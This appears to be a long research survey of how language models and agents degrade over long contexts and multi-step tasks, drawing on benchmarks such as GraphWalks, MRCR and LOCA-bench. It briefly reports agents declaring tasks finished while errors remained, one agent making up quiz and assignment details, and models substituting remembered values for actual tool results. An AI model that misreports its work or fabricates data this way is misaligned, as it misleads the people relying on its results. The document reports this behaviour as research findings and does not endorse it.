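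Unsolved problems still lowered the scores of all four recent models, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. But a model given hundreds of unanswered questions may not know which one to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't fully separate this confusion from an effect of position. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems. Putting a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal scores.

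### Less reasoning and less checking

Extra text can change how a model works on a problem even if the model recognises the text as irrelevant. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, once alone and once after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The models reasoned for less time about the same problems, and got fewer of them right:

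| Model | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | After Shakespeare | Cut in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14% |

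The models whose reasoning shortened the most also lost the most accuracy. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning became 53% shorter. Replacing the Shakespeare text with mathematical lemmas and proofs made little difference to the two models tested this way.

A model can reason much less and still answer almost as accurately. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after an unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. To find out which problems were most affected, Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on two models. The losses were concentrated on problems of medium and high difficulty.

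Most of the lost reasoning was checking. On the easier problems, Qwen3-32B wrote its first candidate answer after about 800 tokens with the problem alone and about 700 after irrelevant text, but with the irrelevant text it wrote 36% less after that answer. The researchers then took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front, although the preceding reasoning was identical. The extra text also raised the model's confidence ratings. For solutions it had originally written after irrelevant text, it chose the highest level 41% of the time with the problem alone and 85% of the time with Shakespeare in front.

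Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" raised Gemma 4's score only from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in its window, but to 71.8% when the researchers also removed them. Qwen3.5-27B stayed about 5 points below its normal score even with both changes. After training on examples with irrelevant text, a small model, Olmo 3, reasoned at nearly full length despite it. But the irrelevant text still lowered its score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training, so shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the errors.

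The effect may be weaker in newer commercial models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b by 20% at its highest setting, while GPT-5.5 wrote almost exactly as much as before and GPT-5.4 slightly more. Their average accuracy hardly changed, although answers that became wrong may have been offset by others that became right. The questions were also much easier for the models than the olympiad problems. GPT-5.5 needed only about 500 reasoning tokens for each, far fewer than the olympiad problems took, and Rodionov and colleagues found the least harm on easy problems.

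For an agent, checking its work less is probably more harmful than losing a few points on a test. In the enzyme project, an agent made more confident by a long history would be less likely to question its reason for discarding the six runs.

### Carrying out a known plan

Long tasks usually test a model's planning and knowledge as well as its ability to execute many steps in a row. Sinha and colleagues, whose formula links accuracy per step to the length of task an agent can complete, designed a test of execution alone. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "river" is −30, for example, the total goes from 0 to 14 and then to −16. The model needs no plan, because each turn supplies the next word, and no knowledge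 beyond the dictionary.

All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested did a single step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer directly, without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the task requires no knowledge that the small models lack.

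Reasoning made a much bigger difference. When given all the words at once, models that answered directly could handle no more than about six. Among 2025 models using reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Models can follow some long chains with little difficulty. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open models followed chains of simple "if A, then B" rules about random symbols. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, only some of the reasoning models had declined, the weakest small one to 70%. The number of steps alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. A running total changes unpredictably and must be exactly right at every step, while in a chain of rules each link leads directly to the next.

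### Earlier mistakes in the history

In the running-total task, accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had written before, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

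Both causes contributed. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. But when answering without reasoning, every model, including the very large ones, did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of wrong sums may make another wrong sum more likely.

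With reasoning, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training for reasoning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn without it. If the second reason matters, the result may not apply to recent Claude models, which keep their earlier reasoning in the context window.

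Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy later collapsed. Showing the model only the last few turns worked better. Earlier turns can be dropped in this task because the latest total holds everything the model needs from them, which is seldom true of the latest result in a research project.

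A mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, 400 records one at a time. For each record the model had to write how many it had processed, copy a code, add two numbers and notice whether the code had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never lost count. When Serval raised one count by ten, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Every later count was wrong, even though each step would have been marked correct in the running-total experiment because the model had counted correctly from the previous number. When Serval instead stated the true count before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

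On this task, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in all 20 runs, but its copying and adding stayed about as accurate as before. The extra length is unlikely to explain this, because each block was removed after its turn and the input at step 100 was only 14% longer. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates, halving its error rate, but also made it lose count in every run. In a further experiment with irrelevant text, Serval saw counting errors in 15 of 20 runs without an exact reminder of the count and in none with one.

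These results seem to recommend removing mistakes from an agent's history. That can backfire if the mistake has had effects outside the history, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, showed with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used agents that fill in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up each entry with tools. At 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value, they froze the run, edited the history and let one of the two models continue. The wrong value stayed in the plan. The researchers then counted how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, the model got right:

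| History the model received | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| With a note that contained no information | 51% |
| With a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The model did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, even though the rewritten one contained the correct value and no visible mistake. This may be partly because the model did not return to an entry that looked finished, but most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The honest note had the advantage of supplying the right answer, which the software that manages an agent's history often won't have.

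In a second experiment, an agent had tried to change a database, and the researchers varied both whether the change had taken effect and whether the history reported success. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, a true report raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

Such mismatches also arise without any interference. In the runs that produced the 319 points, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them the plan still held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as entered. The same could happen in the enzyme project if, after a compaction, the summary lists the temperatures as converted to Celsius but one file on disk still has them in Fahrenheit. The next fit would go wrong, and nothing in the history would prompt the agent to check the file.

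### From fixed problems to real runs

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) shows how evidence can mislead without such controls. At first, longer proofs came with longer inputs, and a statistical analysis attributed almost all of the models' failures to length. When the researchers made input length independent of the number of proof steps, both mattered to a similar degree. Even on questions that required no deduction, accuracy fell from 99% to 86% as the typical input grew from 133 to 2,604 tokens.

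Compaction can shorten an agent's history, but it can't reduce the number of steps a problem needs. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compared runs by nine coding agents making interdependent repairs to a program. Tasks with more repairs were harder even among runs with similar amounts of text in the context window, so a shorter history would probably have solved only part of the problem for those agents.

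Causes are much harder to trace in ordinary agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified agents' mistakes as either new or consequences of earlier ones, and new mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Sinha and colleagues read the records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that fails twice in a row may be imitating its own mistake, or it may be working correctly from a file that the first mistake spoiled. Removing the mistake from the history would help in the first case but could make things worse in the second.

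The controlled tests give clear results because the researchers decided in advance which text was relevant. Shakespeare is irrelevant to a maths problem, and the sum requires only the 50 variables. In the enzyme project, nobody can tell at call 100 whether the rejected runs are clutter or evidence. Most of the models in these experiments also had to answer from the text they were given, whereas an agent can run code to check a count or open the original files to check a summary. Each check adds text to the history and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

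## Benchmarks of long inputs: finding one fact and combining many

By late 2026 the best models could find almost any single passage in a million tokens of text, but they were less reliable when the answer depended on many passages. The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, fixed sets of test items that developers run on each new model. Researchers have had to make these tests harder several times because models kept reaching the maximum score.

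### Early tests

The first popular test was the *needle in a haystack*. In November 2023 the engineer Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among Paul Graham's essays, then asked GPT-4 for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He varied the length of the text and the sentence's position in it. A few months later Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of such needles in inputs of up to a million tokens. The test was easy partly because nothing else in the essays looked like an answer.

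In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) surrounded the answer with more confusing text. They gave models a question and 20 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo got about 76% of the questions right when that passage came first, 63% when it came last, and 54% when it came tenth, which was slightly worse than with no passages at all.

In 2024 researchers at Nvidia published RULER, a set of thirteen artificial tasks that include finding several planted facts, following chains of variables and listing the most frequent words. They called a context length *effective* for a model if the model scored at least 85.6% at that length, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models they tested had advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more, but only about half reached that score at 32,000 tokens.

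### Telling similar passages apart

The multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) benchmark hides the passages a model must find, called needles, among near-copies. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an online survey, treats MRCR v2, OpenAI's second version of the benchmark, as the main test for comparing models.

A typical item is a very long conversation in which a user has asked for hundreds of short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are identical, say for a poem about tapirs, and each produced a different poem. At the end, the user asks for the sixth poem about tapirs, word for word. The model has to find all the tapir poems, keep track of their order and copy the right one. The score is the similarity between its answer and the correct text, so copying the wrong poem lowers the score much more than getting one word wrong.

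An agent on the enzyme project would face a similar problem if it had fitted the same curve eight times with different exclusions and needed the error figure from the sixth fit. But the MRCR question specifies which copy to return, while the agent would have to work out that it needed the sixth.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came close to the maximum on the eight-needle version:

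| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Willison commented that OpenAI might have solved one of the persistent problems with long inputs. That seems right for this kind of retrieval. The figures are each model's best score across all reasoning-effort settings, so a user who chooses a lower setting may get worse results. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models.

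### Following links through a graph

Suppose the agent has to find every result affected by the ten runs recorded in Fahrenheit. It must trace those runs to the tables that include them, then to the fits, and then to the conclusions. Computer scientists call this a *breadth-first search*, which starts at one point and collects everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on.

OpenAI's GraphWalks, published in 2025, tests this with artificial data. It fills the context window with a list of one-way links between points, or *nodes*, whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. Some items require a breadth-first search from a given node, while others require only listing a node's *parents*, the nodes that link directly to it.

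Here is a list with eight links:

C → F, A → B, D → H, B → E, C → B, E → A, A → C, B → D

The nodes exactly two steps from A are D, E and F. A links to B and C. B links to D and E, and C links to B and F, but B doesn't count because it is only one step from A. A third step leads from D to H and from E back to A, so H is the only node exactly three steps away.

Now suppose the model overlooks one link, A → B. It will think that B is two steps away, by way of C, and everything beyond B will also be in the wrong place:

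| Steps from A | Correct answer | Answer without A → B | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | C | 67 |
| 2 | D, E, F | B, F | 40 |
| 3 | H | D, E | 0 |

The *F1 score* penalises both missing and extra nodes. It is twice the number of correct nodes in the model's answer, divided by the total number of nodes in the model's answer and the correct answer. At two steps, the model gave two nodes, one of them correct, and the correct answer has three, so the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40, or 40 out of 100.

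A missed link lowers the score less on a question about parents. The parents of B are A and C. A model that overlooks A → B will answer C and score 67, and the mistake can't lead to others because the search stops at the parents.

### Scores at 256,000 and one million tokens

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives these F1 scores:

| Task and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
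|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its scores should be about the same where its safeguards don't intervene.

At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes in finding parents. It missed one node in each of four runs, always in the same problem, and none in a fifth. At a million tokens, its score for parents fell by only 2.5 points, while its breadth-first score fell by 11.7. This pattern would be expected if the model occasionally overlooked a link and these errors compounded in breadth-first searches. A model that reads each relevant link correctly 99% of the time would complete a search that depends on 50 links without error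 only about 61% of the time.

By contrast, Opus 4.8's two scores fell by similar amounts, 16.0 points for parents and 17.8 for breadth-first search, so at a million tokens it already had trouble finding the links.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain because OpenAI reported that model's scores, while Anthropic ran the Claude models itself with two changes to the test. It clarified that the question was about nodes at exactly a given depth, and it gave full marks for an empty answer when that was correct, which the original rules scored as zero. These changes may account for some of the gap, but they can hardly explain why GPT-5.5 lost 31.6 points on parents between the two lengths.

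### Newer models and a change of test

By early 2026, the best models scored about the same on shorter versions of GraphWalks. On breadth-first items below 128,000 tokens, AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists OpenAI's o3 at 77.3% in April 2025, GPT-5.2 at 94% that December and GPT-5.4 at 93% in March 2026. At a million tokens, the June scores still left plenty of room for improvement.

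But Anthropic then replaced GraphWalks with ProgramBench in the long-context part of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a program it can run, along with its documentation, but can't see the source code. It has to write new source code that reproduces the program's behaviour, and hidden tests check the result.

Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode of up to a million tokens. It then continued from its own code in four more episodes, each with a fresh context window, and reached 93%. Mythos 5 went from 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 from 80% to 90%. In later testing under somewhat different conditions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

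Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because its runs vary in length up to the full window and resemble practical work. It is closer to an agent's work than a list of random links is. But a single score for runs of all lengths doesn't show where reliability begins to fall, and an agent that forgets part of its program can reread the file. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 14 points at finding parents in a million tokens, but by only 4 after the first episode of ProgramBench. Fable 5.1's small lead over Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence that it is better at reading a million tokens.

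The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes neither GraphWalks nor MRCR, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes MRCR but not GraphWalks. The score tables above don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. To compare the leading models of December 2026 directly, someone would have to run the same test on all of them.

### Counting and comparing

Oolong, a 2025 benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, includes questions whose answers depend on nearly every line of the input, whereas the answer to a graph search depends only on the links along the way. Some items are long lists of text messages, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to say whether spam or ordinary messages are more common, or how many spam messages a certain user sent. The messages aren't labeled as spam or ordinary, so the model has to judge each one and keep count. Other items use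 transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how often a player rolled a certain number.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens, even with partial credit for near misses. A count off by one gets 75% of the marks, and a count off by five gets 24%. The low scores are consistent with the BAPO theory, in which majority questions count as hard. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

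An agent can use code for simple counts, but code helps less in deciding how many of 48 laboratory notes show that the experimenter doubted the instrument, because the agent must first read and judge each note.

AA-LCR, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about real documents. Each question comes with a set of company reports, legal texts, academic papers or similar documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. One question gives a percentage fall in operating income and asks for another measure of profit for whichever company and quarter had that fall. The model has to compare figures across several reports to find the one that contains the answer. When the test appeared in August 2025, o3 scored highest, at 69%. People who tried the questions got 40% to 60% right on their first attempt.

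Artificial Analysis no longer includes AA-LCR in its main index. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the current version combines nine other tests, most of them of professional work, coding and science. AA-LCR's inputs fill only about a tenth of today's largest context windows, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model uses the rest.

### Questions about scientific papers

Most tests built on scientific text use much shorter inputs. Qasper, from 2021, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. People wrote the questions after reading only the title and abstract, so they didn't know whether the paper contained the answer, or where. The best models of the time scored at least 27 F1 points below people. A typical paper takes up perhaps 1% of a million-token window, so Qasper now tests comprehension more than the ability to handle long inputs.

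CURIE, which Google researchers and their collaborators published in 2025, is much closer to scientific work. It has 580 problems in six fields, including materials science, quantum computing and protein research. In one task, the model reads a paper and lists every material mentioned, with the properties measured and their values. In another, it reconstructs a protein's amino-acid sequence from the positions of its atoms. Such tasks require the model to find facts, combine them and apply specialist knowledge.

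The best model scored 32% overall on CURIE. The inputs average about 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, so extreme length doesn't explain the low score. A model might have found the right passage but misunderstood the physics, or understood it but left some materials out of its list. The tested models included Claude 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old, so 32% is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform.

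SciTrek (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) extends the input to collections of whole papers, up to a million tokens. It generates questions from a database of the papers' titles, authors and references, so the correct answers are known with certainty. A model might have to find the paper with the most authors or count the papers that cite a certain work. Models struggled more as the collections grew, even with basic counting. Although the papers are real, the questions concern their authors and reference lists, so a model could answer all of them without understanding any of the experiments.

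### From a graph to a literature

Scores on random graphs may help predict performance in reading a literature, because both tasks involve following links between distant pieces of text. To judge a claim about the enzyme, an agent may have to go from a review to the paper it cites, then to the paper that describes the method, and then to a correction published later. If it misses the correction, it may accept several results that depend on the faulty method, much as missing a link in a graph puts later nodes in the wrong place.

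Scientific papers are easier than GraphWalks in some ways. Important findings appear in many papers, so a reader who misses one mention will probably see another, whereas GraphWalks requires finding a specific link. Names and headings also give clues that random strings don't. A model that scores 79 on a million-token graph might do better with a million tokens of papers.

Other aspects of connecting findings across papers are harder than GraphWalks. Every link in a GraphWalks graph is explicit, correct and written in the same form, so a short program could solve any item perfectly. Papers use different names for the same enzyme, report results under conditions that don't quite match, and contradict each other. An agent has to decide whether two studies measured the same thing before it can connect them, and no short program can make those decisions.

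Training on synthetic tests may also raise scores on them more than it raises general ability. Developers can generate any number of new graphs or tapir poems to train a model on, whereas experts need a lot of time to write and check good questions about long collections of papers. A low score on a synthetic test is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. A model that can't find all the parents in a plain list will probably also miss some of the studies that bear on a question, but success on the list doesn't rule out misreading the studies.

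### Advertised windows and reliable lengths

Anthropic advertises a one-million-token window for Fable 5, but the longest GraphWalks items exceed the limit on the company's public service. Outside users therefore can't reproduce the million-token scores.

Results that stop at a certain length can miss a decline beyond it. GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on OpenAI's needle tests, scoring 98.2% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its results ended at 256,000. *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that the decline past that point became visible only when GPT-5.4's results extended to a million tokens.

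The reliable length depends on the task and on how many mistakes the user can tolerate, so no single number can replace the advertised one. With a threshold of 95 on the F1 score, Mythos 5 is reliable at a million tokens for finding parents but not even at 256,000 for breadth-first search. With RULER's lower threshold of 85.6, all three Claude models in the June table pass on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens, two of them by less than half a point, and none passes at a million. An average score also doesn't show how many answers were completely right, which is what matters to a scientist who needs every affected result.

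Model developers don't always use the whole window in their own tests. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, it allowed up to ten million tokens per question but had the harness compact the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. Cost may have been one reason. On DRACO, a test of writing research reports, it allowed 980,000 tokens without compaction, because compaction did not help much.

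## Controlled tests of agents that use tools

Long-input benchmarks give the model all its text at once. An agent collects its own text by calling tools, so it has some control over how quickly its context window fills. An agent that prints a data file copies every row into the window, but it can instead write a short program that reads the file and prints a single line.

Tool output usually makes up most of an agent's history. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks in simulated workplaces of different sizes. In workplaces that held 128,000 tokens of data, GPT-5.2's history averaged 141,000 tokens, 79% of it tool output. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* recommends a different remedy for each source of clutter: loading tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, processing results in code before they reach the window, and clearing old results from the history.

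### The same task with more data

Zeng and colleagues adapted 15 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In one, the agent has to collect the dates of final exams from a university's course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator can add courses, announcements and emails, including irrelevant ones, while the instructions stay the same. They measured the size of an environment by the number of tokens of tool output an agent would have to read to see everything in it. They made five random versions of each task at each of seven sizes, or 75 runs per size for each model. After each run, a script compared the agent's files and databases with the correct ones, and the agent got no credit for partly correct work.

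| Model | Context window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 80.0% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
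| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3% | 62.7% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0% | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 14.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 56.0% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Part of the decline came from truncation, because the harness cut off the oldest text when a run exceeded the model's context window. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs averaged 433,000 tokens at the 128K size and 1.84 million at the largest, partly because it called tools again to recover what it had lost. But its score had already fallen from 96% to 65% at the 64K size, where its runs averaged only 114,000 tokens. Runs by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens even at the largest size, far below those models' limits, so truncation can explain little of their decline.

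More data also means more work, so it is hard to attribute the rest to context rot. The largest workplace holds 32 times as much data as the smallest. If Opus 4.5 had a 96% chance of handling 8,000 tokens of data correctly and had to get 32 such portions right, it would succeed 0.96³² = 27% of the time, even if it remained as reliable on each portion. Its actual score was 14.7%. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives almost zero, far below its actual score of 21.3%, so many of its failures at the smallest size must have had causes that don't become more likely as data are added, such as misunderstanding the task. Some of the added data were also irrelevant, and the agent only had to ignore them.

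### How the agents failed

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short runs. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on the course pages but ignored the exams listed in emails. Another agent analysed a website experiment correctly but wrote the existing column name "A_conversion %" as "A_conversion_pct", despite instructions not to change the names.

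A third agent searched an online shop for certain products. It fetched the first page of the catalogue, which listed 100 of the shop's more than 200 products, found no matches and stopped. When the data doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 received only 12% more tool output on average, so stopping early may have been common.

The fourth failure would be especially worrying in a laboratory. An agent had to report abnormal sensor readings from factory machines. It retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61, within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0, but typed 2.46 when copying the data into a program. The program then correctly reported 2.46 as abnormal. The agent could have avoided the error by having the program read the value directly from the database.

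These are individual examples, and Zeng and colleagues don't give the share of failures that each kind accounts for.

### Remedies and chance

Zeng and colleagues then tried six remedies at the 128K size. Three delete or shorten the history once it passes a set length. The other three are a notice after each call of how much space remains, files where the agent can keep notes, and *programmatic tool calling*, in which the agent writes code that calls the tools and returns only the processed result.

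| Remedy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Clearing old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notices of remaining space | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The standard error of a success rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for GPT-5.2's 38.7% over 75 runs is 5.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 8 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 16 points about once in twenty comparisons. GPT-5.2 succeeded 29 times without a remedy and 27 times with compaction. This calculation treats all runs as independent, but runs on the five versions of a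 task probably tend to succeed or fail together, which adds uncertainty. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces it.

All three models improved with programmatic tool calling, and their combined successes rose from 53 to 78 in 225 runs. That increase is unlikely to be chance, though even GPT-5.2's gain of 8 runs could be chance on its own. Opus 4.5 also improved, from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own.

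The table provides little evidence about compaction. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the harness compacted the history only after 200,000 tokens, but their ordinary runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many runs must have finished without any compaction.

Opus 4.5's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% when it used a ready-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Agent software. The agent started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself, and in some cases made up quiz and assignment details. The 7-point drop could again be due to chance. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) later tested Gemini 3 Flash on the same 75 tasks and found that Claude Code raised its score from 22.7% to 42.7%.

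Xu and colleagues also compared ways of removing text from the window. Clearing old results gave 26.7%, summarizing or compressing text gave between 29% and 36%, and moving old text to files that the agent could reopen gave 44.0%. Their own system, which also shows the agent the size and age of each piece of text in its window, reached 50.7%. Without this display, the four models they tested misjudged the total size of their context by 43% to 84% and archived too much text. With it, Gemini 3 Flash archived text 69 times over the 75 tasks instead of 255, and reopened archived text 105 times instead of 57.

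### Programmatic tool calling on a data file

Suppose one of the enzyme files has 100,000 rows, enough to fill a whole context window if printed. The agent can instead write a program like this:

```
rows = read_table("run_17.csv")        # the rows stay in the program
unit = read_header("run_17.csv", "temperature unit")

if unit is "Fahrenheit":
    for each row in rows:
        row.temperature = (row.temperature - 32) * 5 / 9
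else if unit is not "Celsius":
    stop and print "Unknown unit:", unit

rejected = rows where the rate is missing or negative
accepted = all other rows
save accepted to "run_17_clean.csv"
save rejected to "run_17_rejected.csv"

print unit, count(accepted), count(rejected)
print lowest and highest temperature in accepted
print first 5 rows of rejected
print average rate of accepted, for each whole degree
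```

If the temperatures span 60 degrees, the output is about 70 lines, or several hundred tokens. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the program runs in a separate container and pauses at each tool call until it receives the result. Only what the program prints at the end enters the model's context window. The code also goes through every row, unless the agent writes it to stop after the first page.

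But the model can't detect anything unusual in data that the program doesn't print. If the agent had written a program that silently discarded every reading showing activity above 60 degrees, the later averages would have looked reasonable. The pseudocode therefore prints the temperature range and some rejected rows. A highest temperature of 150 degrees, for example, would strongly suggest that the file header gave the wrong unit.

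How many tokens programmatic tool calling saves depends on the task. Anthropic reports that it used about 38% fewer input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, but cost about 8% more on a customer-service benchmark where the agent makes only one or two calls at a time. Accuracy did not change on either benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares tasks that need different numbers of calls. With 48 calls, ordinary tool calling used 5,097 tokens and programmatic calling used 3,535, but with 30 calls the two were nearly equal. Programs were very good at making all the required calls, but less reliable at combining the results into the right answer.

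In the same tests, when a second call needed the result of the first, models often wrote both calls in one program and supplied the intermediate value from their own knowledge instead of using the actual result. In the enzyme project, an agent might write a program that looks up the failure temperature but uses a remembered value for a similar enzyme in the next calculation, and the program would still run without an error.

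Programmatic tool calling may also be just one way to get the benefit of code. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison on workplace tasks, programmatic calling used fewer tokens than direct calls and did about as well or slightly better. Agents with only a command line, where they could run any program, did better and cost less than either, but this setup gives weaker control over what the agent can do.

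### Newer models on the same tasks

Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, reran the two largest sizes of LOCA-bench with Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, where they work. They kept the model and tools the same and changed only how the agent handled its history:

| Method | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic summaries | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Search through removed history | 88.0% | 66.7% |
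| Programmatic tool calling | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll, the researchers' own system | 89.3% | 86.7% |

At 128,000 tokens, success rates differed little between methods. At 256,000, programmatic tool calling succeeded in 64 of 75 runs and periodic summaries in 49, a gap of 20 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. Scroll, which adds a complete, searchable record of the history to programmatic calling, succeeded in only one more run than programmatic calling alone at that size.

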